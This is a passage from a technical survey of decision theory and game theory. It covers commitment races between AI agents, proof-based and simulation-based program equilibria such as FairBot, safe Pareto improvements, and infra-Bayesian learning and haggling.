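*Should logical probabilities be updateless too?* treats the bargain as a variant of counterfactual mugging with a logical coin. But the mugging problem specifies how Omega rewards the agent, whereas here, as Dai pointed out, a theorist has to work out what the staple machine would do if the digit were even. The paperclip machine has to suppose that the digit is even and the staple machine is in control, then work out whether the staple machine would hand over control for the sake of the odd case.

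The answer depends on when the staple machine chose its policy. If both machines use policy selection, but the paperclip machine chooses while it is still uncertain about the digit and the staple machine chooses after its market has calculated it, the staple machine would keep control if the digit were even. A paperclip machine that hands over control then gets no paperclips whether the digit is odd or even. Its choice was therefore a mistake even by its beliefs at the time, unless it had good reason to think that the other machine was choosing equally early. An agent in a mugging can benefit from ignoring the digit alone, but this bargain requires both agents to ignore it and each to expect the other to do so.

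Dai gives a more practical version in which two people building an AI together must decide how to combine their goals. They could fix the weight of each person's goals now, but these weights will probably look wrong once they learn how powerful the AI is and how efficiently it can serve each goal. Or they could let the AI apply a bargaining formula later, when it knows those facts. By the staple machine's argument, they might even have to bargain as though they knew less than they do. Dai doesn't say which option they should choose.

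### Behind different veils

In some moral theories, people choose fair rules from behind a "veil of ignorance", imagining that they don't know what position they will have in society. The two machines could try to do the same by forgetting the digit. An updateless agent already does something like this to coordinate with its other possible selves.

Demski objects that agents behind separate veils can't tell whether the veils match. To be ignorant of the digit, each machine has to go back to some earlier set of beliefs, and the two sets may differ even if neither includes the digit.

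Suppose the stakes are smaller, so that a machine in control can either make 10 units of what it wants or hand over control and let the other machine make 30 units of what that machine wants. Each machine will honour an exchange if, by its own prior, it expects to get more from the exchange than from no deal. The staple machine's prior gives odd and even digits a probability of 50% each. It expects 15 staples from an exchange and 5 without one, so it is willing. The paperclip machine's prior is cruder and gives an odd digit a probability of 80%. It expects 0.2 × 30 = 6 paperclips from an exchange and 0.8 × 10 = 8 without one, so it refuses. If the staple machine assumes that the other machine shares its prior, it will adopt a policy of handing over control and get nothing in return, when it could have expected 5 staples by keeping control.

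The staple machine could avoid this by learning the other machine's prior, but to do so it must examine the other machine, or calculate how a machine of that kind would begin, before it chooses its policy. This may also reveal things it was supposed to ignore, such as the digit or the fact that the other machine has already committed.

Economists often assume that all players start from a common prior. Demski considers this a good approximation for people because they have long dealt with much the same reality and learned a lot about it. The assumption is also reasonable for copies of a single agent. But if two strangers set aside what they have learned, the main reason to expect their beliefs to agree no longer applies.

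### Whether any theory could do better

Slepnev replied to Demski that no player is best in every multiplayer game, so UDT can't be blamed for failing to be one. In the table for chicken, going straight is the best reply to a driver who swerves, and swerving is the best reply to a driver who goes straight, so no strategy is best against both, whichever theory recommends it. The best way to choose a strategy or a theory likewise depends on which other players exist. Slepnev thinks UDT solves one part of the problem and doubts that game theory will ever reduce to decision theory.

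Demski accepts that no strategy wins against everyone but doesn't think this settles the matter. Single-agent problems have no action that is best in every environment either, but an agent can still find the action that is best given its uncertainty, which is a fairly satisfying answer. In games, the usual answer is a Nash equilibrium, which assumes that the players somehow know one another's strategies. If a game has several equilibria, it is hard to see how they could. The assumption also requires unlimited computation. If the payoffs depend on distant digits of a number that nobody can calculate, the equilibrium is still defined as though the players knew them.

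Demski wants a theory in which an agent reasons about other agents as it reasons about everything else, with no special rules for games. Slepnev's point limits what such a theory could achieve, since it would still have to start from beliefs about the other players. UDT still has a particular difficulty, because an updateless agent relies on those beliefs when they are least accurate.

### Whether capable agents would race

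Yudkowsky thinks commitment races happen only between agents that respond foolishly to an opponent who appears committed. Committing to demand too much benefits an agent only if others give in, and they can respond to unfair demands in a way that makes such demands not worth making. Yudkowsky expects sufficiently intelligent agents to see this and to play so that none gains by being more sophisticated than the others.

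Soto agrees that agents could behave this way but sees no strong reason to expect that most will. They would have to agree on which demands are unfair, and that judgment depends on early beliefs. An opponent might punish anyone whose idea of fairness differs from its own, by the same reasoning Yudkowsky gives for punishing unfair demands. Soto also doubts that intelligence alone will solve the problem. A more intelligent player finds it easier to beat a human at Go but no easier to beat a copy of itself. As agents become more capable, they find better ways both to cooperate and to get a little more than their share.

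*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve* (2025) makes a more detailed case for optimism ("ASI" stands for artificial superintelligence). It argues that agents don't need to hurry, because an agent only has to finish its commitment before it simulates the others. Until then, it can think for as long as it likes about what would be reasonable. The agents will then probably make roughly compatible demands, and they can word their commitments so that slightly incompatible demands do little harm.

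In the post's example, two agents each claim 51% of a pie. Each destroys whatever the other takes above 49%, plus half a percentage point of the other's share for every point its own share falls below 51%. Each punishment triggers a smaller one in return, until both agents are left with 47%. If each claimed 60%, the same kind of rule would leave them with only 20% each, so the scheme works only if the agents already have similar ideas about a fair division.

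The author first put the chance that the solution works at 75%, because an agent deciding what to commit to might imagine the others accurately enough to be influenced by them. A few days later, the author reported a potentially fatal flaw. An agent could add an exception to its commitment and yield to any opponent that bound itself to an ultimatum without knowing about the exception. This seems harmless, since the exception doesn't encourage anyone who could foresee it. But if many agents reason this way, those who bind themselves early and in ignorance win, which brings back the race to commit first.

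A commenter had already given a different reason for optimism: a refusal punishes the earlier decision to become inflexible, even if the opponent can no longer change its mind. If inflexible opponents are often created by agents seeking an unfair share, others will learn to refuse them, and the tactic will stop working. After finding the flaw, the author thought this might be the better argument, but only if the refusal can influence a simpler mind that can't simulate the one refusing. That might be possible if the more complex mind decides by simple principles that the simpler one can anticipate.

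## Coordination by proof, by simulation and by learning

A simple mind can adapt to a complex one only if it can find out what the complex one will do. Theorists usually study this in a program game, where each player submits a program instead of choosing an action. The programs read each other's source code and then choose for the players. The standard example is a prisoner's dilemma with these payoffs, the first player's given first:

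| | Second player cooperates | Second player defects |
|---|---|---|
| First player cooperates | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| First player defects | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Without the programs, each player gains 1 by defecting whatever the other does, so both defect. In the 1980s, economists found that if both players submit "cooperate if the other program is identical to this one, otherwise defect", both programs cooperate, and neither player can gain by submitting a different program.

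Cooperating only with an identical program works only if the players have agreed on the exact text. Caspar Oesterheld, who studies such games, gives an example in a 2026 interview on the podcast AXRP (episode 49). One player's program cooperates if the two programs are the same and otherwise defects, while the other player writes "if the programs are different, defect, else cooperate". The programs mean the same thing, but their text differs, so they defect against each other.

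### FairBot

FairBot bases its choice on what the other program does rather than how it is written. It searches for a proof in Peano Arithmetic (PA) that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one, and otherwise defects. Slepnev thought of the program, and Barasz and colleagues published it under the name FairBot.

Two FairBots seem bound to defect, since each is waiting for a proof about the other. Andrew Critch put the question to dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists, and without a hint every one of them got it wrong at first. In fact they cooperate:

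1. Suppose PA proves that both programs cooperate.
2. Each program then finds a proof that the other cooperates, and so it cooperates.
3. So if PA proves that both cooperate, both do cooperate. PA can verify this by examining the two programs.
4. By Löb's theorem, PA therefore proves that both cooperate. Each program finds the proof.

In an earlier example, a self-fulfilling proof based on Löb's theorem led the agent to take $5 instead of $10. Here the same kind of proof has a good result. The argument doesn't require the two programs to have the same text, and as long as PA is sound, no opponent can defect while tricking FairBot into cooperating.

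FairBot also cooperates with a program that always cooperates, although it could get 4 by defecting. The variant PrudentBot avoids this by also requiring a proof that its opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot needs the consistency of PA as an extra axiom for this second proof. PA can't prove its own consistency, and an inconsistent PA would prove everything, including that the defector cooperates. PA alone therefore can't prove that FairBot would defect against the defector.

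### Proof searches with a limit

No real program can search through all proofs. In *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, Critch (2016) studied a FairBot that considers only proofs of up to k characters. Löb's original theorem guarantees that a proof exists but doesn't limit its length, so the proof might be too long for the program to find.

Critch's version concerns a statement p(k) about a program with limit k. Suppose we can prove, for all k at once, that p(k) is true if it has a proof of at most f(k) characters, where f grows fast enough. Then p(k) is provable for every k above some threshold. The proof has to mention k, but writing k takes few characters. If k is 10¹⁰⁰, it has only 333 binary digits, so a limit of k characters leaves ample room.

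Critch proves that two programs cooperate with each other if each cooperates whenever it finds a proof that the other will, provided that both proof-search limits are large enough and allow for the length of the opponent's program. The programs' code and limits can differ.

A program with an enormous limit can therefore cooperate with one whose limit is much smaller, but this does not solve the problem of an agent that can compute its predictor's answer. Once Drescher's agent had worked out the other party's move, it looked for the best reply, and the best reply to cooperation is to defect. FairBot cooperates because its code tells it to, without comparing payoffs, and the weaker program can rely on that. The person who wrote FairBot chose its action in advance, whereas a general agent would have to make that choice itself.

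### FairBot as a grim trigger

Demski has pointed out that one can work out what FairBot does by imagining a repeated game. In each round, "PA proves X" counts as true if X was true in every earlier round. The first round has no earlier rounds, so every such statement is true there and FairBot cooperates. It keeps cooperating until its opponent defects. From the next round on, "PA proves that the opponent cooperates" is false, so FairBot always defects. In the real game, each program takes the action it finally settles on in the repeated game.

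In repeated games, this strategy is called grim trigger. Demski takes it to suggest that even agents that use only logic reach an equilibrium by something like learning from imagined experience. He offers this as an intuition, not a proof, but it helps show where the equilibrium-selection problem now arises.

In the two-button game described earlier, Alice and Bob each win $200 if both press button 2, $100 if both press button 1, and nothing otherwise. Suppose Alice's program presses 2 if it can prove that Bob's will, and otherwise presses 1. Bob's program presses 1 if it can prove that Alice's will, and otherwise presses 2. In the first imagined round, Alice's program presses 2 and Bob's presses 1. Because of those moves, neither program can prove what it needs to from the second round on, so Alice's presses 1 and Bob's presses 2. They win nothing, although each program would have matched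 the other if it had found its proof.

If both programs tried button 2 first, they would win $200 each. Similarly, two programs that defect if they find a proof that the other defects, and otherwise cooperate, will both defect. Löb's theorem does not distinguish between the actions, so the programmers must already agree on which one to try to prove. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, a proposal discussed below, makes the broader criticism that such results concern agents crafted for particular games instead of general reasoners.

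### Simulating the opponent

A program can also run its opponent and copy what it does. If both programs do only this, each runs the other forever. Oesterheld (2018), in *Robust program equilibrium*, prevents the endless loop by having the program sometimes cooperate without looking:

```
def grounded_fairbot(opponent):
    if random() < epsilon:
        return "cooperate"
    return opponent(grounded_fairbot)
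```

When two of these programs meet, each simulation may start another, but eventually one cooperates without simulating its opponent. The others copy this move in turn, so both programs cooperate. If the chance of cooperating without simulating, epsilon (ε), is 1%, a run takes 99 nested simulations on average. The program resembles tit for tat, which in repeated games cooperates in the first round and then copies the opponent's last move.

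Cooperation is an equilibrium only if ε is small enough. Suppose the opponent cooperates with probability p. The program then cooperates with probability ε + (1 − ε)p, and with the payoffs above the opponent expects

1 + 3ε + (2 − 3ε)p.

If ε is 10%, an opponent that always defects gets 1.3 and one that always cooperates gets 3. If ε is 80%, the defector gets 3.4, more than the cooperator's 3. The two payoffs are equal when ε is 2/3. *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* (Oesterheld, 2022) gives this limit.

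The same note shows that this program and FairBot cooperate with each other. If PA proves that the simulating program cooperates, FairBot cooperates. If FairBot cooperates, the simulating program does too, either by copying FairBot's move or by cooperating without running the simulation. Löb's theorem then supplies the proof that FairBot needs. So the programmers don't have to agree on a method. Cooperation with PrudentBot can depend on the details. If PrudentBot requires its opponent to defect against defectors at least 95% of the time, it will defect against a simulating program whose ε is 10%.

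Simulation has a practical advantage over proof, because a program can run an opponent that it can't analyze. But a program that simulates its opponent also cooperates with anything that cooperates unconditionally. In the interview, Oesterheld says that this isn't always a mistake, because an apparently unconditional cooperator may serve a strategic purpose. Its author might choose at random between that program and a second one that cooperates only with those who cooperate with the first. Anyone who exploits the first program would then lose the cooperation of the second. AXRP's host, Daniel Filan, objects that the world contains many more inanimate objects than agents, and an agent shouldn't have to treat a water bottle as a possible partner. A general agent would have to judge which of these situations it was in, which neither the proof-based nor the simulation-based program can do.

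### Three players and a shared source of chance

With three players, a program that simulates both of the others starts up to two new simulations each time it runs. If ε is 10%, each simulation starts an average of 1.8 more, and the process may never end.

*Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) gives a game in which simulating only one opponent isn't enough. Players 2 and 3 can each cooperate, which gives everyone 3, or defect, which gives the defector 8 and the others nothing. Player 1 can take 3 from either of them and give it to the other. If players 2 and 3 both cooperate and player 1 takes nothing, each player gets 6. If player 2 defects and nobody responds, it gets 11. To deter this, player 1 must take 3 from player 2 and player 3 must also defect, which leaves player 2 with 5 instead of 6. But if player 1 simulates only player 3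 and sees it defect, player 1 can't tell whether player 3 is cheating or punishing player 2.

Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs the same sequence of random numbers. Each program counts how many numbers come before the first one below ε. If the count is zero, it acts without simulating anyone. Otherwise it simulates every player, including itself, several times, removing a different amount of numbers from the front of the sequence each time. For example, if ε is 0.1 and the sequence begins 0.5, 0.3, 0.05, the count is two. Removing one number leaves a count of one, and removing two leaves zero. The programs therefore all simulate the same short history and can determine who defected first.

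With this shared source of chance, programs can sustain any combination of payoffs that the game allows and that gives each player more than the others could force it down to. Without the shared source, this general result fails. The two players who should punish Alice run separate simulations with separate random numbers. If she defects rarely and at random, one may see her defect while the other does not, so they can't punish her together. Cooper and colleagues recover the result for games like the one above, in which each player's payoff is a sum of separate contributions from each player's action.

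This wide range of equilibria has drawbacks. In the prisoner's dilemma, one player's program may always cooperate while the other's cooperates only 60% of the time. The first player then expects 1.8 and the second 3.4, and both accept because mutual defection would give each of them only 1. In the AXRP interview, Oesterheld says that such theorems allow very bad outcomes, although game theorists tend to see them as good news, and that players are less likely to settle on the same equilibrium when there are more to choose from. He suggests that there might be fewer equilibria if programs received less information about each other, such as a single measure of how similar they are. He adds that nobody has yet proved the corresponding theorem for proof-based programs with shared randomness, though he expects it to be true.

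### Agreeing on a rule

Agents that share a rule for resolving conflicts might not need to inspect each other so closely. An updateless agent could compare joint policies, which specify what every agent does after every observation. It would score each policy with a social-choice rule, a formula for combining several parties' preferences, and carry out its own part of the highest-scoring policy.

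In the game of chicken described earlier, each driver gets −10 if they crash and 0 if both swerve. If only one swerves, that driver gets −1 and the other gets 1. Suppose the rule is to multiply the drivers' gains over a crash. Both swerving scores 10 × 10 = 100, and one swerving scores 9 × 11 = 99, so both should swerve. A rule that adds the payoffs would give all three outcomes without a crash a score of 0, so it would not help the drivers choose among them.

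Geometric UDT multiplies gains in the same way, but its parties are hypotheses within one agent, which calculates the answer only once. Separate agents must reach the same answer independently, so they need the same rule, the same view of what happens if they fail to agree, knowledge of each other's goals, and priors that are close enough. Even with a shared rule, the paperclip and staple machines with the smaller stakes would disagree about whether to exchange, because the exchange benefits both under one machine's prior but not under the other's.

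The agents could instead defer to a common adviser. Two agents may face a long series of choices with chances to gain a little at the other's expense. They can't list all of these in a contract, but each can resolve to follow the advice of some simple algorithm if the other does. They don't need to meet the adviser, as long as both can work out what it would recommend. Two branches of one agent would naturally choose the earlier self they both developed from, and updateless decision theory can be seen as this special case. Strangers might choose the founder of a shared religion, or a council that combines several advisers. Nesov has a related idea in which the algorithm works like a contract.

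This could also help a powerful agent that faces a weak predictor, since the predictor would only have to run the simple algorithm. But the predictor would need reason to believe that the agent will obey the algorithm. The agents must also choose the same adviser, and the one that is easiest to agree on may not be the best. A resolution to make only symmetrical agreements is itself a commitment, and an agent that expects others to make it may gain by refusing first. The agents could therefore still race to commit first, this time over whether to adopt the resolution.

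### Making failure cheaper

Players can make a safe Pareto improvement without agreeing on who should yield. One outcome is a Pareto improvement on another if it is better for someone and worse for nobody. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (2024) considers changes to the players' programs, and calls a change safe if no player does worse than before, whatever the original programs were, and someone does better in at least one case. It uses renegotiation, in which the programs work out the outcome they would have reached and replace it with a Pareto improvement.

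Suppose the two drivers can each pay a fine of 2 instead of crashing. They agree to act as they otherwise would, except that whenever both would have gone straight, they stop and pay. Each is then better off by 8 than in a crash, and all other outcomes stay the same. A driver who swerves while the other goes straight still loses 1, which is less than the fine, so a driver who would have yielded still has a reason to do so.

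Replacing the crash with "both swerve" changes the incentives, even though it looks like a bigger improvement. A driver who would have yielded can now go straight and get 0 instead of −1, which reduces the other driver's payoff from 1 to 0. The guarantee holds only if the original programs don't change, so a driver who expected the other to yield may reject this replacement and accept the fine.

*Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) states a similar condition for pairs of games. It matches each outcome of one game with an outcome of another game that has the same structure, and requires every player to do at least as well in the second outcome as in the first. In either form, the players need a common understanding of what they would have done by default. If several outcomes improve on the default, the players also need to agree on which to use. This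 leaves a smaller bargaining problem, but failing to solve it no longer means a crash.

### What ordinary learners settle on

People learn to coordinate from experience, and a learning agent might do the same without anyone choosing its programs or rules. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) proves a limit on this for a common type of learner, which estimates how much reward each action brings and increasingly takes the action with the highest estimate. If its estimates become accurate and its policy settles down, every action that policy takes must be the best one, given that the agent has that policy. Philosophers call such a policy ratifiable.

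In one version of Newcomb's problem, the predictor knows the probability q that the agent one-boxes, but not what it will do on a given occasion. One-boxing earns 10q on average and two-boxing earns 5 + 10q, so two-boxing earns 5 more at any value of q. A learner that keeps trying both actions will learn this and two-box increasingly often, which lowers q. The only policy it can settle on is always two-boxing, which earns 5, although always one-boxing would earn 10.

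A learner that stops exploring may keep one-boxing because it never finds out that two-boxing pays more. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that a learner will settle on a policy. Bell and colleagues show that a ratifiable policy always exists if the rewards change smoothly with the policy, but that some learners circle it forever.

These learners have trouble with coordination too. If two players in the button game both use the learner's policy, that policy can settle on always pressing button 2, always pressing button 1, or pressing button 2 a third of the time. All three are ratifiable, so accurate estimates don't rule out the worse ones. This happens because the learner compares actions while holding its policy fixed, as a causal decision theorist holds the contents of the box fixed.

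### Planning for the worst prediction

Infra-Bayesianism, which Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alex Appel, has the agent compare whole policies. Kosoy explains it in an earlier AXRP interview. An ordinary Bayesian agent can learn its environment only if one of its hypotheses describes that environment completely. No hypothesis can do this when the environment contains a predictor at least as complex as the agent. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, so it can describe some features of the world and leave the rest open. For example, it might specify only that every second bit in a sequence is 0.

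The agent judges a policy by its expected value under the worst distribution in the set. Suppose that, under one hypothesis, the chance of rain could be anything from 30% to 45%. A ticket that costs $4 and pays $10 if it rains then has an expected net value between −$1 and $0.50. The agent values it at −$1 and doesn't buy it. When the agent has several hypotheses, it averages their worst-case values, weighted by each hypothesis's prior probability.

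For repeated Newcomb problems, Kosoy uses a hypothesis that lets Omega predict anything, but adds that the agent receives infinite utility if a prediction turns out to be false. The agent never sees a false prediction, so nothing in its experience contradicts this. Since it plans for the worst case, it can ignore the possibility that Omega is wrong:

| Problem and policy | If Omega is right | If Omega is wrong | Worst case |
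|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb: take one box | $1,000,000 | infinite | $1,000,000 |
| Newcomb: take both | $1,000 | infinite | $1,000 |
| Mugging: pay if asked | $4,950 | infinite | $4,950 |
| Mugging: refuse | $0 | infinite | $0 |

The agent therefore one-boxes and pays. In the mugging, Omega may act on its prediction when the coin falls heads, although the prediction can be tested only on tails. But the coin falls tails half the time, and a one-half chance of infinite utility still has infinite expected utility. Kosoy and Appel later replaced the infinite reward with an empty set of possible outcomes, which expresses more directly that a false prediction is impossible. This avoids having to describe the world in which Omega is wrong, since it is enough that this case can never be the worst one.

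The agent must still want to pay after the coin has fallen tails, but it would refuse if it conditioned every distribution on tails. Kosoy's update rule therefore keeps two extra numbers: the prior probability of the branch the agent is in, and the value it expects from the branches that tails ruled out. If Omega predicted payment, paying is worth ½ × (−$100) + $5,000, or $4,950, as before. If the agent refuses, the worst case is that Omega predicted refusal, and the total is zero.

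The method fails on one version of Newcomb's problem with transparent boxes, in which Omega fills the large box only if it predicts that the agent would leave the small one on seeing the large one full. Suppose the agent would do so, but Omega wrongly predicts that it would take both. Omega then leaves the large box empty, so the agent never sees it full and the prediction is never tested. The agent's worst case is therefore $1,000, whatever it would have done on seeing a full box. Kosoy's condition for success is that the environment must not punish the agent for what it would do in situations that have zero probability. One remedy is to make the agent occasionally act at random, which gives every prediction some chance of being tested, though Kosoy finds this a little hacky.

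Kosoy says that an agent that repeatedly plays a problem satisfying the condition will converge to the payoff of the best updateless policy if its prior includes a suitable hypothesis. To handle logical coins, Kosoy proposes giving the agent a computer on which to run programs. The agent treats the computer as part of its environment and learns the results of calculations as it learns anything else.

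### Haggling

Two agents of this kind don't need complete models of each other. *Infra-Bayesian haggling*, which expands an idea of Kosoy's, describes how they might come to cooperate in a repeated game. Each agent has a finite list of hypotheses about how the others respond to it. It picks a hypothesis under which it can get the highest payoff, acts on it until experience refutes it, and then picks again from those that remain.

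In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, both agents begin with the hypothesis that the other will cooperate while they defect. This fails for both, so they try hypotheses that predict slightly lower rewards. If they lower their expectations at similar rates, they may reach mutual cooperation. If one agent has fewer hypotheses that predict high rewards, it concedes sooner and ends up with a smaller share.

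They also have to start cooperating at the same time. The proposal relies on "password" hypotheses, such as "if I play this sequence of moves, the other agent will cooperate for as long as I do". The sequence needn't mean anything to the other agent. Each agent tries passwords of various lengths until both happen to finish one together. Both then cooperate, so neither hypothesis is ever refuted and neither agent has a reason to try another.

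The post proves only that if one of an agent's hypotheses is true of its environment and the agent is patient enough, its long-run payoff will be at least what that hypothesis guarantees. This result concerns one agent and doesn't imply that two will cooperate. The post only conjectures that agents will find the best outcome when a single outcome is best for everyone, and that two players will usually end up close to a Pareto-efficient outcome, meaning one that can't be made better for one player without being made worse for another. With three players, two may form a coalition and shut out the third, and one of the post's examples ends in an outcome that isn't Pareto-efficient. In a review, Kosoy calls the work potentially important but says that there isn't yet even a rigorous conjecture about where such agents converge.

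Haggling agents can have different priors and different lists of hypotheses, which is an advantage over a shared social-choice rule. But they must all use the same type of learning algorithm, and each must be able to test a hypothesis without ruining its prospects if a different hypothesis is true. Grim trigger violates the second requirement, because an agent that opens by defecting against it will never see it cooperate again. If Demski's reading of FairBot is right, haggling agents also can't safely play against FairBot, the strategy that represents successful cooperation by proof.

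### Problems that come only once

All these learning results assume that the agent faces a problem many times. Demski has objected that some problems come only once. Suppose Omega predicts that the agent will repeat its last choice. One-boxing then costs $1,000 now and adds $1,000,000 to the next round, so it is worthwhile if the agent values a dollar in the next round at more than a tenth of a cent now. In the last round, one-boxing has no later benefit, so the agent two-boxes. If Omega can foresee this, it leaves the box empty, and the agent does worse than one that would predictably one-box.

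Kosoy first replied that if Omega's initial guess is fixed and the agent cares mostly about the first round, two-boxing gives it more utility. Demski accepted this but was thinking of a predictor that reads the agent's code and is right from the start. Kosoy then asked how the agent could know the predictor is accurate, since a much more powerful agent could do the opposite of what the predictor expects. The agent has to learn this, perhaps by meeting a series of predictors, and it will then also learn that one-boxing leads to a full box. Kosoy thinks questions about a single decision with no prior learning are poor starting points and may not even make sense.

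Demski answered that the history needn't consist of real events. An agent with time to think could practise on smaller problems chosen at random, and might discover that it does better by deciding early when a predictor is watching. It could then act well the first time it meets a real one. Kosoy found this reasonable and described how an agent with a computer attached might do it. Suppose the predictor can simulate the agent only if the agent runs no programs that need more computing power than the predictor has. The agent can learn that if it avoids such programs and cooperates, the predictor will cooperate too. Unlike Drescher's agent, it then has a reason not to simulate its predictor.

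The two also disagree about what the agent should practise on. Kosoy would pair learning agents from a population for single games and show each agent its opponent's source code, so that they learn from experience how to reason about code. *Infra-Bayesian haggling* considers a similar arrangement and finds that it needs a new idea, because agents that meet a new opponent each time can't lock in a cooperative outcome. Demski doesn't want the designer to supply the practice problems. In Demski's view, an agent that understands the rules of chess should be able to improve by imagining games against itself, and it should find relevant imagined cases for other decisions in the same way. It would then have to judge which of those cases resemble the one it is in.
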